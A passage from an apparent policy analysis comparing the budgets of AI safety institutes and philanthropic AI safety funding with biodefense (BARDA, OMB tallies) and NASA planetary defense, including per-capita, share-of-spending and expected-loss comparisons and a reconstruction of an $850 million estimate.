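The bulletin treats Schmidt Sciences, a foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, more strictly. It counts only a $10 million safety research program for 2025, not the foundation's whole AI portfolio, most of which is for beneficial uses of AI and for making it more capable.

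### Other public funders

*A genealogy of AI safety* instead lists individual grants from 2005 to June 2026, with a source for each, and leaves out donors' annual totals and pledges to avoid counting money twice. The grants total about $764 million. The public money includes $159 million for AISI, $74 million for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million for Australia.

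This method leads to the doubtful conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The history's total for grants from all funders from 2024 through mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than the bulletin's figure for Coefficient in 2025 alone. Government programs tend to be large and public, so they are easy to list, but a list is likely to miss many of the hundreds of smaller grants that foundations make. These gaps may explain governments' apparent lead.

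The $159 million for AISI is also a different kind of figure from a foundation's grants. It must mostly be money that AISI received, since AISI puts the grants it can offer at just over £15 million, or about $20 million. It probably doesn't include everything AISI received, because the taskforce's £100 million in start-up funding and the £66 million planned for 2025–26 already add up to about $222 million.

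AISI may pay for many of its grants from its own budget, and the universities that receive them may report the same money as research spending. A tally should count each sum once, at its original source, the taxpayer or donor.

ARIA, the British agency for speculative research, shows why an agency's total is a poor guide to its safety work. It had committed more than £500 million across its programs by 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Safeguarded AI, one of 15 programs, accounts for roughly a tenth of that if the $74 million figure in the history section is right. In February 2026 ARIA also announced £50 million for a laboratory where start-ups can demonstrate new AI hardware, which might make AI cheaper but isn't safety research.

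In 2025–26 ARIA redirected parts of Safeguarded AI, its safety program, toward technical foundations and tools for future approaches. It also signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025, so the two may share some projects. ARIA's figure is a commitment to be paid out over several years, and the agency can still stop projects that don't work.

### What companies spend

The estimates for AI developers are much weaker. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the leading developers spent $400 million to $700 million on internal safety work in 2025. It adds $150 million to $250 million from philanthropy, $100 million to $200 million from governments and $50 million to $100 million from universities, for a total of $700 million to $1.25 billion.

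These ranges are rough, and the one for philanthropy looks too low, since the funder bulletin's figure of $525 million for 2025 is more than twice the top of that range. Listing universities separately may also count some money twice, because governments and foundations pay for much academic research. The range for companies could be just as far off, and there is no list of grants to check it against.

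Companies disclose little that would help in estimating their safety spending. Their published accounts, where they exist, give totals for costs such as research or computing and don't list a safety team's salaries and computer time separately. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to the Reuters story in Dunya News. The highest estimate of safety spending by all the leading developers together is less than 6 percent of that, so a small change in how one company classified its costs could be larger than the whole estimate.

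Better disclosure would not settle what counts as safety spending, because much safety work also improves the product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and therefore easier to sell. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on the technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice in the industry. EA Crux Project still lists it among the main uses of companies' safety money.

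Suppose a developer spends $100 million teaching a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It might have spent $80 million of that anyway, because customers want a model that follows instructions. The company could truthfully report $100 million for work that makes the model safer. A skeptic could count only the $20 million that safety concerns added. Outsiders can't observe what the company would have spent without those concerns, and its managers may not know either.

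Counting people avoids some problems with company accounts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. With 300 people, EA Crux Project's range for company spending would be $1.3 million to $2.3 million per person, which is believable given the industry's pay and computing costs.

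But a headcount also depends on how safety work is defined. An engineer who protects a model from theft, a lawyer who writes its usage policy and a researcher who improves RLHF could each be counted or left out. Olson called the estimate rough, and it supports only the conclusion that the staff working mainly on safety are few compared with those making models more capable.

### How biodefense arrived at a total

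The US government has spent years on the same problem with biodefense. In 2017, neither Congress nor the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) officially tracked total health security spending, according to Watson and Watson's *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (2017). They proposed that agencies label the relevant programs in their budgets so that OMB could add up the spending. *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), by the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, similarly proposed an official tally across agencies as part of the president's budget request.

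Congress required a tally of biodefense funding in a 2019 spending law, according to *Congress Takes Another Step Forward to Execute Panel Recommendation* (2019). A later defense law told OMB to issue a single definition of biodefense for all agencies. In January 2023, OMB's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put the fiscal 2023 request at $11.3 billion across 16 departments and agencies. That total includes $59 million for NASA, which a search of the obvious biodefense agencies would miss.

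OMB dealt with mixed programs by counting a percentage of their funding. If an agency had a $100 million program to monitor diseases and judged that 40 percent of it supported biodefense, the tally would include $40 million. The percentages are estimates, and readers can't check them because OMB's published table gives only each agency's total.

OMB also tried to divide the total by type of work, with less success. When a program served several purposes, OMB split the money equally among them, whatever the real division. It couldn't place $2.9 billion, about a quarter of the total, in any category. In OMB's summary, preparedness, response and detection account for about 90 percent of the funding, but they make up only 68 percent once the unplaced money is included. OMB concluded that its categories were dated and overlapping, and did not match how agencies budget.

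The exclusions affect the total even more. OMB left out classified programs and emergency money for COVID-19. It also kept separate a Biden administration proposal to spend $88.2 billion on pandemic preparedness over five years, outside annual appropriations. That proposal was nearly eight times the total.

Academic researchers had been publishing their own totals since the early 2000s. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense in the fiscal 2014 budget request. Only $835 million of this was for programs devoted entirely to preventing, preparing for or limiting deliberate biological attacks on civilians. The rest was for programs that also served purposes such as public health or basic science, and including them made the total eight times as large. A program that helps hospitals handle a surge of patients, for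 example, is useful after a biological attack or an earthquake.

Sell and Watson's count excludes general disaster programs with no mention of biodefense in their mission or description, money solely for pandemic influenza, and military programs with no civilian use, but OMB's tally includes pandemic preparedness. Part of the difference between the two totals comes from these counting rules rather than growth in spending.

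The series later widened its subject from biodefense to health security, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Watson and Watson put health security funding for fiscal 2017 at $12.9 billion, almost twice the biodefense total for 2014. Only about 13 percent of the 2017 funding, or $1.7 billion, was for programs against bioterrorism. Most of the increase between the two totals came from the broader definition.

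### Rules that would work for AI

The easiest rule to adopt would be Sell and Watson's, which separates dedicated programs from mixed ones. In the British package, the £160 million for AISI and the agentic unit would be dedicated AI safety spending, and the £319 million for biosecurity and cybersecurity would be mixed. Dedicated programs would be a third of the combined total, compared with an eighth for American biodefense in 2014. Publishing both the dedicated and mixed sums would let readers choose a definition without reclassifying every item.

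OMB's percentages could then narrow the range. The British total would be £240 million if a quarter of the mixed money counted as AI safety, and £399 million if three-quarters did. Officials would have to publish and explain the percentage for each program, because an agency can choose a higher percentage to look more committed to a popular cause.

A count of American spending would also need OMB's wider search, because the American center's $10 million leaves out other agencies' tests of how well AI models can hack. Some of that testing is classified, so a public total would still be incomplete. Noting the gap, as OMB did for biodefense, would at least keep readers from mistaking the published figure for the full amount.

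A tally also needs a rule for which year to count money in. In fiscal 2009 the civilian biodefense total jumped from about $5.5 billion to $8.2 billion, then fell back to $5.7 billion. Most of the jump was $2.2 billion for Project BioShield, which the government could use over five years. Sell and Watson therefore also published totals without BioShield. Counting all of AISI's extra £120 million in the year it was announced could create a similar false peak. A tally should also replace planned spending with actual spending when the accounts appear, as *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson 2018) did for earlier years.

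A spending total should exclude estimates of need. In its July 2026 multiyear budget, ASPR estimated that federal agencies need $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from fiscal 2025 through 2029. About half of that would go unfunded at the levels proposed for 2026. The Institute for Progress's $84 million figure for the American center is also an estimate of need.

Sell and Watson relied on a program's title or mission, which would work badly for AI because the names keep changing. A search for "AI safety" in budget documents would now miss both the British and the American institute, while a search for "AI" and "security" would find the National Cyber Shield. Anyone compiling a tally would have to read what each program does.

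## The budgets side by side

BARDA's budget is about 220 times that of the American AI center, CAISI, and 27 times that of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). BARDA's is also larger in the fairer comparisons that apply to it, though sometimes by much less. NASA's asteroid program receives only a slightly larger share of its government's spending than AISI does, and a smaller share if the NEO Surveyor telescope is excluded. CAISI remains far behind in almost all of the fairer comparisons. It does best when compared with NASA's asteroid program at the same age.

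### Budgets, staff and shares

The table uses the latest annual figures. Its last column shows how much each body gets out of every million dollars or pounds that its government spends. That column is based on rounded totals for annual government spending: £1.37 trillion for Britain, $7 trillion for the US federal government, C$590 billion for Canada's and A$800 billion for Australia's.

| Body | Annual budget, US$ million | Staff | US$ million per employee | Per million of government spending |
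|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 2,208 | 268 FTE | 8.2 | 315 |
| NASA planetary defense | About 340 | 4.5 FTE | 76 | 49 |
| DTRA, Cooperative Threat Reduction only | 283 | Not found | Unknown | 40 |
| AISI | 80 | At least 110 | 0.7 | 44 |
| CAISSI | Up to 10 | 20 to 40 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Canada's institute | 7 | Not found | Unknown | 17 |
| Australia's institute | 5 | Not found | Unknown | 9 |
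| European AI Office, safety unit | Not found | Over 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japan's institute | Not found | About 30 | Unknown | Unknown |

AISI's £60 million is about £44 of every £1 million in UK public spending (£1.37 trillion). CAISI's $10 million is about $1.40 of every $1 million in US federal spending ($7 trillion). DTRA's total budget is larger than the $283 million shown, which excludes money from accounts it shares with other defense agencies.

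The bodies rank very differently by staff than by budget. BARDA has about two and a half times as many people as AISI, and NASA's office has fewer than any AI institute with a known headcount. Budget per employee mostly reflects how much work each body buys from others, which is why NASA's tiny office has the highest figure. AISI's figure is $0.7 million, but a published comparison with Japan's plans implies that it has about 200 staff, which would lower the figure to $0.4 million, within the American center's range.

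The last column, which shows each budget as a share of total government spending, changes the ranking most. By this measure, Britain spends about as much on AISI as the United States spends on either planetary defense or Cooperative Threat Reduction. CAISSI's share is about a thirtieth of AISI's and the lowest of the four AI institutes with known budgets, although its budget in dollars is larger than those of the Canadian and Australian institutes.

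Under the House's fiscal 2027 bill, planetary defense would have about $325 million, including money for the telescope. If Congress also gave CAISI the $27 million that the administration requested, NASA's planetary defense budget would be 12 times CAISI's, down from 34 times. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects only $81.0 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2028, when the telescope will be nearly finished. That is about the same as the £60 million ($80 million) planned for AISI in that period.

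AISI's budget would match NASA's projected planetary defense budget for 2028 only if AISI received no further funding. HM Treasury has promised it an additional £120 million. If that is spread over three years, AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year ($134 million), well above NASA's projection.

### Finding threats, without the spacecraft and stockpiles

AI institutes mainly look for and study dangers. The closest match at NASA is the program that searches for and tracks asteroids and researches ways to deflect them. Its budget was $41 million in fiscal 2025. AISI has about twice that amount and CAISSI about a quarter.

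The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a larger budget than NASA's asteroid program even after subtracting AISI's grants to outside researchers. AISI advertises more than £15 million in grant funding. If all £15 million came out of a single year's budget, £45 million ($60 million) would remain, about one and a half times the asteroid program's $41 million. This comparison favors NASA, because its $41 million still includes money for outside research.

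BARDA has no separate budget for analysis. The nearest equivalent is the $105.7 million it spends on salaries and related costs, because its own staff judge trial results and decide which products to continue.

| US$ million | Whole budget | Search, tracking and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 2,208 | 106 |
| NASA planetary defense | 340 | 41 |
| AISI | 80 | 80 |
| CAISSI | 10 | 10 |

On this measure, BARDA's lead over AISI falls from 27 times to 1.3 times, and its lead over CAISSI from 220 times to 11 times. The comparison is rough because BARDA's staff do a lot of contract management as well as analysis. DTRA can be compared only by headcount. Its research and development directorate has 392 military and civilian staff, many of whom work on weapons effects and targeting. That is about 13 times as many as the American center has, if the center has 30.

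There is a good case for including NEO Surveyor, because the spacecraft's purpose is to find asteroids, which fits better under search and tracking than under deflection. An AI institute's closest equivalent is the computing it uses for tests, and much of AISI's computing comes from public machines outside its budget. A fair comparison should therefore include major equipment on both sides or on neither.

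With NEO Surveyor's cost spread over its lifetime, NASA's asteroid search costs $174 million a year. AISI's share of public computing is unknown, but if it were worth £30 million ($40 million) a year, AISI's total would be $120 million, and NASA's would be about 1.5 times as large. AISI and the asteroid search therefore have budgets of similar size, and which is larger depends on how one counts equipment. The American center's budget is much smaller than both either way.

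### Three years after founding

AISI and the American center both turned three in November 2026, while the older programs have had decades to grow. The founding date of NASA's program is harder to choose, and the choice greatly affects the result. The table gives older sums in approximate 2026 prices, adjusted for US consumer inflation.

| Body | Founded | Year compared | Annual budget then, US$ million | In 2026 prices |
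|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2023 | 2026–27 | 80 | 80 |
| CAISSI | 2023 | 2026 | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
| NASA's near-Earth object office | 1998 | 2001 | About 4 | About 7 |
| NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office | 2016 | 2019 | 150 | About 190 |
| BARDA | 2006 | 2009 | Over 440 | Over 680 |

It is fairer to date NASA's asteroid program from 1998 than from 2016, because the office NASA opened in 2016 took over a search that had been running for many years and was already growing fast. If the program began in 1998, the American AI center has more money than NASA's program had at the same age, and AISI has more than ten times as much. If it began in 2016, NASA's program had far more money after three years than either AI institute.

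The asteroid program stayed small well past its third year. For five years after Congress ordered a much harder search in 2005, NASA spent under $4 million a year on it, which Dreier says was less than the travel budget for employees at NASA headquarters. Growth began in 2010, when the White House proposed a fivefold increase. In a later paper, Dreier put the rise over 15 years at 4,175 percent, from $3.3 million to $137.8 million.

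The laws often followed events in space. Dreier links them to a close approach by the asteroid Asclepius in 1989, the impact of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 on Jupiter in 1994, and the Apophis close approach in 2004. But the large budget increases came years after the last of these. Similarly, the American AI center's allocation was still $10 million a year in November, months after the attack on Hugging Face, ABC News reported.

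NASA's history is a poor argument for waiting, though. Its asteroid program missed its 2020 deadline by a wide margin, partly because of those years of low funding. The delay did no harm only because no large asteroid hit Earth in the meantime. The number of dangerous asteroids also barely changes from one decade to the next, whereas AI models gain new abilities within months.

BARDA's figure of $440 million a year is the average of a $2.2 billion appropriation for Project BioShield that the government could spend over five years. It excludes BARDA's research and influenza money, so the true total was higher. BARDA also had a head start, because Congress had set up BioShield two years before it created BARDA. The Pentagon gave DTRA an even larger head start by forming it from several working agencies, so its size at age three is almost meaningless for this comparison.

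### The $850 million claim

The share of government spending is also the basis of the claim by IFP that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. The calculation takes two steps. With AISI's advertised £66 million, they are:

£66 million ÷ £1.37 trillion = 0.0048 percent

0.0048 percent × $7 trillion = about $340 million

Using the £60 million planned for 2026–27 gives $307 million. Small errors in the two national totals have little effect on this result. Both governments' spending is probably a few percent higher in 2026–27, but the two increases largely cancel out. The calculation needs no exchange rate because its first step gives a percentage.

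IFP's article doesn't show the inputs behind its $850 million figure. With the same national totals, AISI would need a budget of £166 million a year to produce that figure. That is the sum of its £66 million in annual funding and the one-time £100 million that the government provided in 2023 to start the original taskforce. The table shows the results for this and other possible inputs, all with a US total of $7 trillion.

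| British funding | British total | Result for the US, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million | £1.37 trillion | 307 |
| £66 million | £1.37 trillion | 337 |
| £66 million converted to $88 million | £1.37 trillion, left in pounds | 452 |
| £100 million | £1.37 trillion | 511 |
| £66 million + £100 million | £1.37 trillion | 848 |
| £66 million | £544 billion | 849 |
| £240 million | £1.37 trillion | 1,226 |

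Two rows reproduce the published figure. If IFP added the start-up money to the annual budget, it counted a one-time payment as if AISI received it every year. Alternatively, IFP may have used a smaller British total, such as the sum of the limits on departments' day-to-day spending, which is roughly £500 billion to £550 billion. Those limits exclude most welfare payments and debt interest, while the $7 trillion for the United States includes Social Security, Medicare and interest. Dividing by the British total and multiplying by the American one would therefore inflate the result. Either explanation could be right, or IFP may have used inputs that aren't in the table.

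One could also argue for a figure above $340 million, because the British total includes local councils and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while the American total leaves out states and cities. All levels of American government spend roughly $11 trillion a year. Applying AISI's share of British spending to that total gives £66 million ÷ £1.37 trillion × $11 trillion, or $530 million. This is probably the highest defensible American equivalent of the budget AISI had when IFP published its article.

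The corrected $340 million still supports IFP's broader point, since it is 34 times CAISI's appropriation and four times the budget IFP proposes for an equipped center. It also equals NASA's planetary defense budget this year. But the United States wouldn't necessarily need that much to do AISI's work. A country with nearly four times the government spending doesn't have four times as many frontier models to test, and IFP itself asks for only $84 million.

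### Compared with investment in AI

An institute's size can also be judged against the industry it examines. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that ordinary comparisons between countries understated the US shortfall, because the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute. The group concluded that America's "investment in safety simply doesn't match its investment in advancement".

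Stanford University's AI Index counted $109.1 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 and $4.5 billion in Britain. With those figures, the ratios are:

- United States: $10 million ÷ $109.1 billion = $92 of institute funding for every $1 million invested
- Britain: $80 million ÷ $4.5 billion = about $17,900 for every $1 million invested

Britain's ratio is almost 200 times the American one, while its budget is eight times as large. The American ratio is also out of date and makes CAISI look better funded than it is. If investment has tripled since 2024, the center has about $31 for every $1 million invested. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, which equals the center's annual appropriation about every seven hours.

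The 200-fold gap is misleading, however, because AISI tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not mainly from British companies, and American investors fund much of those three companies' work. For every $1 million of combined American and British investment, AISI has about $700 and CAISI has $88. The ratio returns to eight because both budgets are now divided by the same investment total.

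The United States would have to give its center nearly $2 billion a year, close to BARDA's budget, to match Britain's ratio of $17,900. Britain would match the American ratio of $92 if it cut AISI's budget to about $410,000, enough to employ one well-paid tester.

Investment is a weak guide to the cost of testing. Suppose one company spends $100 million to develop a model and another spends $1 billion. Checking whether each model gives useful instructions for making anthrax takes similar experts and methods. The more expensive model may need more testing because it can do more, but probably not ten times as much. Much private investment also goes to data centers and to companies that build products on other developers' models. An institute has little reason to test every such product for catastrophic risks.

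This comparison doesn't make sense for biodefense or planetary defense. The asteroid threat doesn't come from an industry, and drug companies' investment funds remedies for biological threats more than it measures the danger.

### Compared with expected loss

The comparisons so far ignore how likely each catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Expected loss combines the two. If B is a program's yearly budget, p the yearly probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, then spending per unit of expected loss is:

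B ÷ (p × L)

Asteroids are the best starting point because scientists can estimate how often they hit Earth from craters and telescope surveys. A widely published estimate is that an object at least 140 meters across hits about once every 20,000 years. If such an impact caused $1 trillion of harm, counting deaths and damage, the expected loss would be $1 trillion ÷ 20,000, or $50 million a year. NASA's $340 million comes to $6.80 for each dollar of expected loss.

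For an AI catastrophe that causes the same loss, L cancels out of the comparison. The two budgets are proportionate when:

AI probability = asteroid probability × AI budget ÷ asteroid budget

For CAISSI, that is 1/20,000 × $10 million ÷ $340 million, or 1 in 680,000 a year. If an equally harmful AI catastrophe is more likely than that, the United States spends less on CAISSI, per unit of expected loss, than on asteroids. The table repeats the calculation with the telescope's cost spread over its life, and with the telescope left out. Its last row combines the known budgets of the British, American, Canadian and Australian institutes, since all four study much the same threat.

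| AI budget | Against $340 million (2026) | Against $174 million (telescope spread out) | Against $41 million (no telescope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, $10 million | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 82,000 |
| AISI, $80 million | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four institutes, $103 million | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

All of these probabilities are low. The highest, 1 in 8,000 a year, is just over 0.1 percent per decade. Someone only mildly worried about AI could therefore conclude that the institutes have less money relative to the risk than planetary defense does.

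The assumption of equal losses matters a great deal. NASA OIG describes 2020 LD, an asteroid 50 to 200 meters across that astronomers discovered only after it had passed Earth. An impact would have released as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT and leveled buildings more than 20 kilometers away. Over a large city, that would be one of the worst disasters in history, but most of Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated land, where an impact might kill few people.

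The draft Great American AI Act counts much smaller events as AI catastrophes. If the AI event caused a tenth of the asteroid's loss, the break-even probability for CAISSI would be ten times higher, at 1 in 68,000. For an AI disaster that threatens all of civilization, the right comparison is an asteroid at least a kilometer across. Those hit roughly once in 500,000 years, which would lower the break-even probability to 1 in 17 million.

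NASA also protects against asteroids of other sizes. The 18-meter object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than 1,000 people, and objects that size hit far more often. A complete estimate would multiply the probability by the loss for each size and add the results. That would raise both the expected loss from asteroids and the AI probability at which the budgets are proportionate.

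### Why expected loss does not set the budget

The AI risk estimate in the formula is mostly opinion. Astronomers can check their impact estimates against thousands of observed objects, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe as harmful as the asteroid impact at 1 in 1,000 would multiply CAISSI's budget by 680, to $6.8 billion. An estimate of 1 in 10 million would cut the budget to $680,000, and the formula provides no way to decide between the two estimates.

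Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, the best use of another dollar would depend on how much risk it removes. By April 2025, NASA had found about 45 percent of the asteroids at least 140 meters across, and none of those is likely to hit Earth in the next century. The yearly chance of an impact by an undiscovered one is therefore about 0.55 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 36,000. If NASA reaches its target of finding 90 percent, that chance will fall to 0.10 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 200,000.

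NEO Surveyor, which costs $1.6 billion, is meant to make most of that difference, a reduction of about 1 in 44,000 a year. This calculation treats an asteroid as harmless once astronomers have found it, although someone might still have to deflect it or evacuate people.

If the yearly risk from AI were 1 in 1,000, the institutes would need to reduce it by only about 2 percent to achieve as much. A large risk justifies a large budget only if the spending can reduce it, and nobody knows whether $1.6 billion of testing would achieve that 2 percent reduction. The testing might help developers fix a weakness that would otherwise have led to a disaster, or it might produce excellent reports on models that developers release anyway.

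Past spending also distorts the comparison. The figure of $6.80 per dollar of expected loss uses the chance of an impact by any large asteroid, including those NASA has already found and ruled out. Counting only the undiscovered ones lowers the expected loss to $27.5 million a year and raises the ratio to about $12 per dollar. With 90 percent found and a budget of $81 million, as NASA projects for 2028, the ratio would be $16 per dollar, even though the budget would be less than a quarter of today's. A high ratio can therefore be a sign that earlier spending worked. AI institutes have no equivalent count of the dangers they have found and the share that remains, so their ratio can't be adjusted this way.
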